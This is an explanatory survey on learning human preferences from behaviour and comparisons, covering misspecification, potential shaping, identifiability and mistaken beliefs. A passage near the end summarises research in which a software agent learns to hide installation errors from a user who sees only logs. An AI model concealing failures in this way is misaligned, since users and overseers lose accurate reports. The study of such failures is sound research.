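A robot can find a person's true preference only if that preference is among the candidates it considers. Suppose the owner doesn't mind the arm carrying coffee over the laptop but wants it to keep away from a dog asleep nearby, and only Route C avoids the dog. The robot has features for route length and the laptop, but none for the dog. It asks the owner to choose between Routes A and C, the owner picks C, and the robot becomes 98% sure that they want to protect the laptop. It stops asking and takes Route B, past the dog. Asking the owner to choose between B and C would have exposed the error, but the robot expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

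More answers may not help. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated person cared about a feature that one of the robots did not have. That robot performed worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted them as feedback on the two features it had.

A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce what really happens (*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, 2025). In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues examined how misspecification affects a learner that chooses its own questions. They simulated people who accepted or refused gambles, and a learner that assumed these people maximised expected utility. When the assumption was correct, choosing questions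 by information gain led to good predictions sooner than asking at random. When the people followed prospect theory instead, questions chosen by information gain led to worse predictions than random ones, even after 100 answers.

Sloman and colleagues explain the effect with a learner that fits a straight line to a curve. The line is a reasonable compromise if the data cover the whole curve, but if they come from only one part, it fits that part well and the rest badly. A learner that chooses the most informative questions tends to collect data from only one part. The damage usually grew with the gap between the model and the truth. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found the same pattern in simulated moral choices, where chosen questions did worse relative to random ones the further a person's preferences were from anything the learner could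 represent.

An error in β can affect both which question the robot asks and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects in simulations where the robot could request demonstrations, comparisons or a decision about when to stop. When people were very reliable at comparisons and poor at demonstrations, the right β was especially important for choosing what to request. When the robot overestimated people's reliability at everything and demonstrations were their strongest skill, the right β was more important for interpreting the answers.

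Moderate errors in β may be tolerable. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested a method that selects both the conversations to ask about and the people to ask. Its performance remained stable when random errors of up to 3 were added to β during selection. However, this was a simulation for language models in which only the choice rule's parameter was wrong, whereas Sloman's learner assumed the wrong rule.

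A low β is a sensible precaution against people's mistakes, and it also reduced the harm in Sloman and colleagues' simulations. They also suggest adding some exploratory questions. The coffee robot could occasionally ask the owner to choose between B and C, even though it expects to gain only 0.03 bits of information from the answer. A careful owner would pick C 27% of the time and a hurried one 12%, so if the owner picked C every time, the robot would have evidence that neither description fits.

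## What can choices not reveal, even in unlimited number?

Suppose the robot knows that its owner follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, knows every option the owner considered, and has watched long enough to learn the exact probability of each choice. Several reward functions can still explain everything it has seen. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices in the setting where the robot observed them. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited observation would rule out every other one. Rawat and Rust describe the lack of identifiability as a basic difficulty that economics and machine learning share.

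### Constants and scale

Adding the same number to the reward of every option doesn't change any choice, so choices between coffee routes can't reveal how much the owner values the delivery. A robot that has seen only these choices can't predict how the owner will use the off switch. The careful owner in the earlier example, who gained 3 points from a delivery, usually pressed "off" when the arm started along Route A, but an owner who gained 30 would almost never press it.

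Choices also don't reveal the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as doubling β. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual convention of fixing the amount of randomness and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This does no harm when a robot plans for one person, because doubling every reward leaves the same route best. But the units differ between people. If one member of a household avoids the laptop more consistently than another, that person may care more about it or may just make fewer mistakes. The robot can't tell from their choices whose wish is stronger when the two conflict.

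### Reward now or reward later

Choices leave more unknown when the robot watches a person act step by step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. More generally, a person may choose an action for its own sake or for where it leads, and the robot sees the same choice either way.

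The mathematics makes this exact. With β set to 1, a person in state s who looks ahead chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here γ is the discount factor, and E averages over the states s′ that might come next. Q and V play the same roles as in the earlier calculation for demonstrations. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives

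ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The robot can therefore learn how much better one action is than another in the same state, and nothing else. Now take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and alter the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Under the altered reward, Q falls by h(s) for every action in state s. If V falls by h in every state, the future part of an action's value falls by γ · E[h(s′)]. This cancels the amount added to the action's reward, leaving only −h(s). All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so V does fall by h. The differences between actions stay the same, so the person behaves exactly as before.

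Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change in 1999, and researchers now call it potential shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established the corresponding result for economic models in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the formula covers everything that step-by-step choices leave open. Whatever values somebody assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

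r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) − γ · E[V(s′)] + V(s)

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the robot observes only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states to much more general state spaces, which would include the continuous positions of a robot arm.

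### Two doors and two rooms

Suppose the owner stands in a hall with two doors. Door a leads to room 1 and door b to room 2. In either room the owner takes one more step, and then the episode ends. The owner gains 1 point for using door a, perhaps because it is lighter, and nothing for anything else. The discount factor is 0.9.

Let h be −5 in room 1 and 0 everywhere else. The altered reward for door a is 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, and the altered reward for the step in room 1 is 5. The altered rewards describe someone who hates door a but loves room 1.

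| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Using door a | 1 | −3.5 |
| Using door b | 0 | 0 |
| Step in room 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Step in room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of door a | 1 | 1 |
| Total value of door b | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of door a, rooms swapped | 1 | −3.5 |
| Total value of door b, rooms swapped | 0 | 4.5 |

Both reward functions predict that the owner will use door a 73% of the time, so a robot cannot tell them apart however long it watches. If a builder then swaps the rooms, so that door a leads to room 2 and door b to room 1, the owner will still use door a 73% of the time. But a robot that had settled on the altered reward function would expect the owner to use door b more than 99.9% of the time, despite its long record of perfect predictions.

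The error arises because the robot attached −3.5 to the door itself. Cao and colleagues point out that if rewards can also depend on where an action leads, potential shaping keeps the same behaviour best in every environment. Recalculating the alteration for the new layout would give a reward of 1 for door a and −4.5 for door b, and door a would stay one point better overall. But a robot that learns from behaviour cannot do this recalculation. It never saw door a lead to room 2, so any reward for that event fits its observations.

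### What each kind of evidence leaves open

If the owner compares complete trajectories and answers by the Boltzmann rule with a known β, the odds reveal the difference between the total rewards of any two trajectories. With enough pairs, the robot knows every total up to one shared constant, so it can rank all its plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what an unlimited supply of this and several other kinds of evidence leaves open. None of these kinds of evidence can reveal the reward for a step that was impossible in the setting observed.

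| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Actions of someone who never errs | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions under the Boltzmann rule | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories, Boltzmann rule | Potential shaping with the same h in every starting state |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, Boltzmann rule | Nothing about steps that are possible |
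| Comparisons of clips, no errors | The scale, and in some settings everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories, no errors | The scale, and potential shaping with the same h in every starting state |

In the house with two doors, comparisons of complete trajectories can't distinguish the true reward from the altered one, because the totals are 1 and 0 under both. Comparisons of short clips can distinguish them. If the owner compares a clip of somebody using door a with a clip of somebody using door b, and each clip stops at the doorway, the true reward predicts that the owner will choose door a 73% of the time, and the altered reward predicts 3%. This works only if people score a clip by the reward inside it. An owner who judges by regret would give the same answers under both reward functions, since door a is the better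 decision by one point in each.

Comparisons have a clearer advantage when outcomes depend on chance. The earlier owner subtracts 2 points for a trip over the laptop with a 1% chance of a spill. They might value a spill at −200 points and not mind a dry crossing, or they might subtract 2 points for every crossing, wet or dry. Their actions reveal only the average, which is −2 in both cases. Asking them to compare a dry crossing with a spill would distinguish the two, because the outcomes differ by 200 points in the first case and are equal in the second. If a fault raised the chance of a spill to 50%, a crossing would average −100 points in the first case and still −2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap has no limit, because reward functions that fit all the old behaviour can give an action any average reward once the probabilities of its outcomes change.

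If a person's errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, they show how large the differences between rewards are, so someone who never errs reveals less. Choices involving gambles can reveal these sizes even when the person makes no errors. For example, a careful owner values Routes A, B and C at −5, −2 and −3. They would be indifferent between Route C for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of Route B and a one-third chance of Route A, which shows that C's value lies two-thirds of the way from A's to B's. This works only if the owner weighs probabilities accurately.

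Whether a gap matters depends on what the robot will do with the reward. A robot that only has to choose the best door in the unchanged house can use the altered reward safely. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough to find the best behaviour in the setting observed. Error-free comparisons are the main exception, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much, so they can't settle which risks are worth taking. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of evidence narrows down the reward more than either alone, as long as each rules out something the other does not. But they expect evidence gathered in several settings to help more, because most kinds of evidence leave similar gaps within one setting.

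### People who discount differently

The calculations above assume that the robot knows how much the person cares about the future. Van der Laan and colleagues also treat this discount factor as known, because working it out from choices requires further assumptions or other sources of information.

Behavioural research suggests that people don't use a constant discount factor. Hyperbolic discounting fits their choices better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym, where joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would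 rather go home.

People can deal with this reversal in three ways. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never joins. Skalse and Abate built a version of the Boltzmann rule for each. For naive and sophisticated people, they proved that behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by a counterpart of potential shaping, which depends on how the person discounts.

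This can mislead a robot even when nothing in the house has changed. Suppose the owner of the two-door house gives the next step half the weight of the present one. A reward of 3.5 for door a and −5 for the step in room 1 then explains their behaviour as well as the true reward does, because 3.5 − 5/2 = 1. If the robot plans on the owner's behalf with a discount factor of 0.9, that reward makes door a worth 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, and the robot chooses door b. With the true reward, it would have chosen a. Skalse and Abate prove that for almost any task with a fixed end, some equivalent reward function leads to the wrong plan unless the robot gives the next step the same weight as the person does. A robot meant to help someone act on their long-term interests therefore needs more than observations of their impatient behaviour.

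### Assuming that one action's reward is known

Economists usually close the gap left by potential shaping by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the reference action is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out why this is enough. If b is the reference action and its reward is 0, the equations above give

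V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] − ln P(b | s)

where s′ is the state that follows b. Everything here except V is known, and the equation has only one solution. Once the robot has V, the observed probabilities give Q for every action, and subtracting the discounted future leaves the reward.

Suppose the robot in the house assumes that door b and each step in either room have a reward of 0. V is then 0 in both rooms, and in the hall it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The value of door a is 1.31 + ln 0.73 = 1. Room 1 adds nothing to that value, so the robot correctly concludes that door a has a reward of 1.

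Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any behaviour can be represented by some reward function that satisfies it. This is right for the observed setting. But suppose the owner actually hates door a and loves room 1. The robot still infers a reward of 1 for door a and 0 for room 1, and its predictions fit perfectly until someone swaps the rooms. No observation in the original house could reveal the error. A bus company can look up the price of an engine, but a household robot rarely knows independently what any action is worth to its owner.

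*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses another normalisation to select a single reward function from the equivalent ones. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some reference way of behaving. Fixing the reward of a reference action is a special case, in which the reference behaviour is to always take that action.

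They also show that some questions need no normalisation. A robot can use the logarithm of each choice probability as a stand-in for the reward, which gives −0.31 for door a and −1.31 for door b. The stand-in differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which shifts the value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount. The robot can therefore calculate exactly how much better one policy is than another for the owner in the same house. But if the robot took the stand-in for the true reward, it would be treating the owner as someone who never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods based on maximum entropy implicitly make this assumption.

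### Assuming that only places matter

Many methods in machine learning assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. A robot using such a method can't attribute the owner's choice to a liking for door a, so it must attribute it to the rooms. From a one-point difference between the doors, it infers that room 1 is better than room 2 by 1/0.9, or about 1.11 points. After the swap, the robot predicts that the owner will use door b 73% of the time, but the owner actually uses door a 73% of the time.

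A robot can sometimes detect that this assumption is false. If two doors led to the same room, an owner whose reward depended only on places would use them equally often, so a clear preference for one door would contradict the assumption. Cao and colleagues express the test as a set of equations, one for each action in each state, with only one unknown per state. For most behaviour that breaks the assumption, these equations have no solution. The two-door house is too small for the test to work.

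Even when the assumption is true, choices reveal the reward only in some settings. Two states are linked if a person can step to either of them from the same place, or if a chain of such links connects them. When each action has only one possible outcome, Cao and colleagues prove that choices fix a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. This condition fails in a building with two groups of rooms where every step leads from one group to the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 points to every room in one group and subtracting 10 from every room in the other does not change behaviour, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

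Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method from 2017, uses this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the person's behaviour from the robot's. One part of the classifier is meant to represent the reward and another the potential h. Kang shows that, when each action in a given state always leads to the same outcome, perfect training reveals the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which the robot could have found by counting choices. Separating the reward from h also requires that the reward depend only on the state, that the states be suitably linked and that training have converged exactly. If outcomes depend on chance, the available actions must also differ enough in where they lead.

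### Assuming that the reward is simple

A reward with only a few weights allows little potential shaping. The coffee robot's reward depends on length and seconds over the laptop, and no choice of those two weights could reproduce a hidden preference for one corner of the table. But the reward could still include a feature whose weight is impossible to learn, such as how much closer each movement brings the cup to the owner. Without discounting, these amounts add up to the same total on every route from the same start to the same end, so the owner's choices among those routes can't reveal the feature's weight.

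Shehab and colleagues studied a harder case, in which preferences change over time. An agent might explore, then get thirsty and look for water, then head home. Allowing a separate reward at each moment adds a new ambiguity each time, so they looked for the reward function that explained the behaviour with the fewest changes. They tested this on a grid of 25 squares, over 50 time steps, with rewards that changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact choice probabilities or 8 million recorded trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only about one. It never reported more changes than there were, so a person whose wishes changed often could look steadier than they were.

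They also tried assuming that the reward was always a mixture of a few unknown features. They inferred the reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two other grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The predictions were almost as good as those from the true reward. Two older methods did worse in both grids, and in the grid with barriers their predictions were worse than assuming that the agent would behave as it had before. The true reward in this test consisted of two features, one for home and one for water, so the experiment shows how useful the assumption is when it holds. The harm from a false assumption is harder to measure, because a simple reward function can fit all the observed behaviour and still be wrong.

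### Watching under a deadline

A robot can separate present rewards from future ones by observing how a person behaves near a deadline. Suppose the owner sometimes reaches the hall with time for only one more step. The rooms then no longer affect the choice, so someone with the true reward still uses door a 73% of the time, compared with 3% for someone with the altered reward.

Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this works in general. The reward must stay the same over time, the robot must know what each state is worth at the deadline, and the person's possible paths must be varied enough. For example, if room A opens onto rooms B and C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B, seven time steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The inference fails if people's preferences change when they are short of time. An owner who avoids a heavy door only when hurrying would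 appear to always dislike it.

### Watching in a second setting

The robot could also watch the same owner before and after the rooms are swapped. Let d be the reward for door a minus the reward for door b, and let m be the reward in room 1 minus the reward in room 2. If the owner uses door a 73% of the time in both layouts, the robot has two equations:

- **Original rooms:** d + 0.9m = 1
- **Swapped rooms:** d − 0.9m = 1

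The only solution is d = 1 and m = 0, so the owner likes the door and doesn't care about the room. An owner with the altered reward would have switched to door b, and the same method would have given d = −3.5 and m = 5.

Cao and colleagues prove that two settings are typically enough to fix the reward up to a constant, provided actions lead to sufficiently different places in each. Repainting the hall would not help, because the doors would still lead to the same rooms. A small difference between the settings is enough in theory but requires very precise observation. If each door in the second layout led to the wrong room 1% of the time, an error of 0.1 in the measured difference between the owner's two sets of choices would change the estimate of m by 5.6 points. If the doors were completely swapped, the same error would change it by 0.06.

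Some settings also reveal more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* describes two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one determined the weights well enough for both, while unlimited feedback in the other left open some weights that would cause bad behaviour in the first. How much feedback can reveal depends on which differences in features the available trajectories can show, so a robot that can choose where to observe someone should look for a layout that makes the person trade off as many features as possible.

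This remedy assumes that the owner's preferences stay the same when the setting changes. Suppose that during the building work someone also oils door b, and the owner now likes it one point better than door a. After the swap, they use door b 73% of the time. The robot's equations give d = 0 and m = 1.11, so it concludes that the owner prefers room 1 and has no preference between doors, although the owner has never cared about the rooms.

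### Watching several people

Two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can take the place of two settings. Suppose a second member of the household has a discount factor of 0.5. This person's choices reveal d + 0.5m, while the first person's reveal d + 0.9m. If both people favour door a by one point, then d = 1 and m = 0 again. If both have the altered reward instead, the second person favours door b by one point, because room 1 is worth less to someone who cares less about the future. Cao and colleagues show that for one well-known class of control problems, a difference in discount factors is always enough.

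The robot has to know both discount factors, and the two people have to want the same things, which members of a household often don't. If the second person prefers door b by one point and is indifferent between the rooms, the robot's equations give d = −3.5 and m = 5. The robot then concludes that both people strongly dislike door a and strongly prefer room 1, though neither does.

With two people and two unknowns, the equations always have a solution, so the robot can't detect its mistake. A third person's choices could reveal it. If this person had a discount factor of 0.7, the robot would predict from the mistaken reward that they use each door half the time. If they instead used door a 73% of the time, no single reward function could explain all three people's choices, which would show that at least one of the robot's assumptions was false.

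## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes and false beliefs?

In the previous section, the robot had an exact model of how its owner turned preferences into choices. A real robot has to infer both that model and the preferences from the same behaviour. An owner who sends the arm over the laptop may not mind the risk, may have made a mistake, or may wrongly believe the laptop is waterproof.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem in its most general form. It models a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The robot observes the behaviour π and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

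Suppose the owner takes Route B every morning. All these pairs fit:

| Owner's planner | Reward, A | Reward, B | Reward, C | Route the owner would like best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | −5 | −2 | −3 | B |
| Takes the worst route | 5 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Takes Route B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Takes the best route | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

The owner in the second row wants the arm to go over the laptop and always does the opposite of what they want. The Boltzmann rule allows the same reversal, because changing the signs of both β and every reward leaves its probabilities unchanged.

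Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. Watching the owner in more settings often resolves the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what the owner would do in every situation. Asking questions doesn't help either, since answering is also behaviour, and an owner who always defeats their own aims would do so when answering too.

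This ignorance could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not lead to the right answer, though it is a natural response to seemingly absurd explanations, such as an owner who always does the opposite of what they want. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

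The shortest program that fits the behaviour describes a planner and a reward function that together produce it. A slightly longer program can run that planner on that reward function and add an instruction to behave the same way whatever the reward. The explanation that the owner wants nothing and takes Route B regardless is therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation. Reversing an explanation also adds little length, because the program only has to change the sign of the reward function and make the planner change it back. So the explanation that the owner wants Route A and always fails to take it is about as simple as the explanation that the owner wants Route B and chooses carefully.

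The proofs of these two results require a programming language that can express steps such as changing a sign in little code. The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The results also hold for some measures of simplicity that count a program's running time.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them, and the same person may change their mind. This argument is plausible,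 but the main conclusion does not depend on it, because the empty explanations are already close to the minimum length and the true one can't be much shorter.

### Which assumptions are reasonable?

People infer one another's preferences every day, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Their theorem shows that behaviour cannot justify these assumptions by itself, but other evidence might.

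Evolution could show which planners are likely, because many biases may be sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time to think, at least in the surroundings where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this idea is extremely hard to apply and assumes people want roughly what evolution favoured.

Another source of evidence about preferences is how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game even though Bob is betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. She may also want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Staying in fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them. Reading those steps from her brain would require knowing what each part of it represents, which is itself a hard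 problem.

A household robot can learn something about its owner's preferences without a complete theory of human rationality. If it assumes only that owners do better than chance at getting what they want, it can rule out the possibility that its owner always takes the worst route. It still can't rule out more ordinary explanations, such as that the owner would prefer the direct path but overestimates the risk of a spill.

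### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from examples. They had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people may have different habits for different tasks. They also had to assume either that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

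Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced behaviour. When they knew the person's rewards for some tasks, they first trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks. They then kept the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the reward function until the network's behaviour matched the person's. If they didn't know any of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted both the network and the rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

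They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people in 14-by-14 grid worlds. Six kinds made no random errors. One of these planned optimally, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about what would happen, one was underconfident, and two discounted the future hyperbolically, one in a naive way and the other in a sophisticated way. The other six planned in the same ways but also made Boltzmann errors. For each kind, the robot had 8,000 examples of behaviour, and in the version with known rewards, it knew the rewards for 7,000 of them.

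The table shows how much of the best possible reward a robot would earn by acting on what it inferred. The ranges cover two ways of training the network.

| Robot's model of the person | Average of all 12 | Optimal person | Optimal, with errors | Naive discounter, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes no errors | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 52.8% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
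| Network, learned with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 85.0–86.4% | 86.2–88.5% | 88.4–91.3% | 75.8–82.5% |
| Exact planner, assumes no errors | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 47.7% |

Robots that learned the planner scored between 5 and 10 percentage points higher on average than robots that assumed Boltzmann errors. When the researchers had no known rewards and also left out the near-optimal start, the robot scored between −4% and 3%. The impossibility result suggests this outcome, because the robot then had no way to tell whether people were pursuing their goals or avoiding them.

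Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network outweighed the benefit of learning biases. When the person acted optimally, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. But the exact planner did not allow for random errors. It did very badly with most people who made them, and its average was lower than that of either learned planner. Better networks would shrink the loss from approximation, but the method would still need thousands of examples, which no owner would provide. The study also included no real people.

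### When the person is wrong about the world

A person can plan perfectly and still choose badly because of a false belief. In the two-route example, the owner who valued a spill at −200 points took the detour because of a 1% risk. Another owner might value a spill at only −20 points but believe the risk is 10%. Both subtract 2 points for a path over the laptop, so they make the same choice.

Suppose the true chance is 1%. The first owner is right to prefer the detour, but the second would do better on the direct path, losing 1 point for its length and 0.2 for the risk. To help, a robot has to identify which owner it has.

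Economists usually settle the question by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the coffee example, a robot that made it would conclude that both owners value a spill at −200 points, which is ten times too much for the second owner. Bootstrapped return avoids part of the problem when people compare short clips, because it estimates separately what they expect to happen after each clip.

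A robot that already knows a person's preferences can also use their choices to infer their beliefs. If the robot knew from other evidence that the second owner rated a spill at minus 20 points, it could infer from their choices that they believed the risk of a spill was 10%. The robot could then tell them the real figure.

In professional tennis, the goal is clear enough to tell mistakes from preferences. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how top players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. If servers and receivers had both found their best strategies against each other, every way of choosing serve directions would give the server the same chance of winning the game. But for most of the elite servers, a strategy calculated by dynamic programming would have won significantly more often than the one they used.

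Rawat and Rust explain why such data can reveal what servers believe about their chances. Researchers can reasonably assign the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the reward is no longer unknown. Rawat and Rust also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. Any other motive would distort the result. If a server enjoyed long rallies, for example, the researchers would mistake that taste for a false belief about which serves win. A household robot seldom has a goal as clear as winning a game, although it might for a narrow task such as carrying a cup to the table without spilling it.

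### Judging from a partial view

People who compare trajectories may also be unable to see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for AI systems trained on human comparisons. In their model, the person sees an observation o, such as a log or a video, and forms a belief B about which trajectory produced it. They then choose by the Boltzmann rule, scoring each observation by the average reward under that belief:

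Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ)

Here G(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ.

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, a software agent installs a package on a user's computer. The user sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation fails with its errors hidden, the log shows nothing, just as if the agent had never tried. A trusting user prefers this to a log with an error in it. A learner that assumes the user can see everything will conclude that the user likes what the agent did, and will teach the agent to hide errors. If the user is instead too suspicious of an empty log, the agent learns to print long reports that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given trajectory always produces the same observations, any policy that goes wrong because of the user's partial view must, compared with the best policy, make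 people overestimate its results more, give up real reward so that they underestimate its results less, or do both.

The learner could instead account for the user's limited view. Lang and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly what the user sees and believes, and ask what unlimited comparisons would reveal. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors. Suppose the user thinks both cases are equally likely, and values success at 6 points with errors visible and 4 points with errors hidden. They will treat every successful log as worth 5 points. So will a user who values success at 0 points with errors visible and 10 points with errors hidden. The learner can't tell these users apart from their answers, although only the second wants errors hidden.

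More generally, two sets of total rewards predict the same answers, apart from a shared constant, if their difference G′ satisfies

Σ B(ξ | o) · G′(ξ) = 0 for every observation o

In the example, G′ is −6 with errors visible and 6 with errors hidden, which averages to 0. The theorem also requires that some reward function could produce G′. Sometimes only G′ = 0 meets this requirement, and comparisons then determine all the totals up to a constant. Potential shaping normally leaves the best behaviour in the observed setting unchanged, but the ambiguity from a nonzero G′ can change it.

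In four small simulations, a learner that ignored the person's limited view never found the best behaviour, while a learner that modelled it found the best behaviour in three. In one of those three, the comparisons were not enough to determine the reward, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The coffee robot would face the same ambiguity if its owner rated deliveries through a camera that did not show the laptop.

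### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes can also help a robot infer how strong a preference is. If the two owners who subtract 2 and 20 points for each second above the laptop never made mistakes, both would take Route B every morning, and the robot couldn't tell them apart by their choices. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the first owner takes Route A on about 4% of mornings and the second practically never does. If the robot starts with even odds on which owner it has, and that owner doesn't take Route A for 100 mornings, the odds become about 36 to 1 that it has the second owner.

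*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some problems a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals it completely. The paper also simulates people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and an inflated sense of control. In small random problems, every bias tested except a simplified form of loss aversion could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than rational behaviour, as long as the robot knew the bias and its strength.

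Their driving simulation shows why. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed swerves off the road to overtake, because they do not look far enough ahead to see that this is a bad idea. There were four possible reward functions, so the robot started with 2 bits of uncertainty. It gained 1.0 bit of information from drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.8 from those who planned five, and less than 0.01 from those who planned seven.

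Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, though they tested no real people. A bias like this helps the robot infer preferences only if people's behaviour still varies with those preferences. A robot that misunderstood why someone was swerving would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Uncertain decisions

Uncertainty about the facts can also make a choice reveal more about preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfect test shows that the traveller is healthy, nobody would choose quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about the government's priorities. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the government weighs public health against freedom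 of movement.

They model a person who must choose between two actions without knowing which is right. In the coffee example, suppose the owner thinks there is a probability q that the arm will spill the coffee, and can stop it in time. A needless stop costs c and a spill costs 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. Stopping costs c(1 − q) on average and carrying on costs (1 − c)q, so the owner should stop the arm whenever

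q ≥ c

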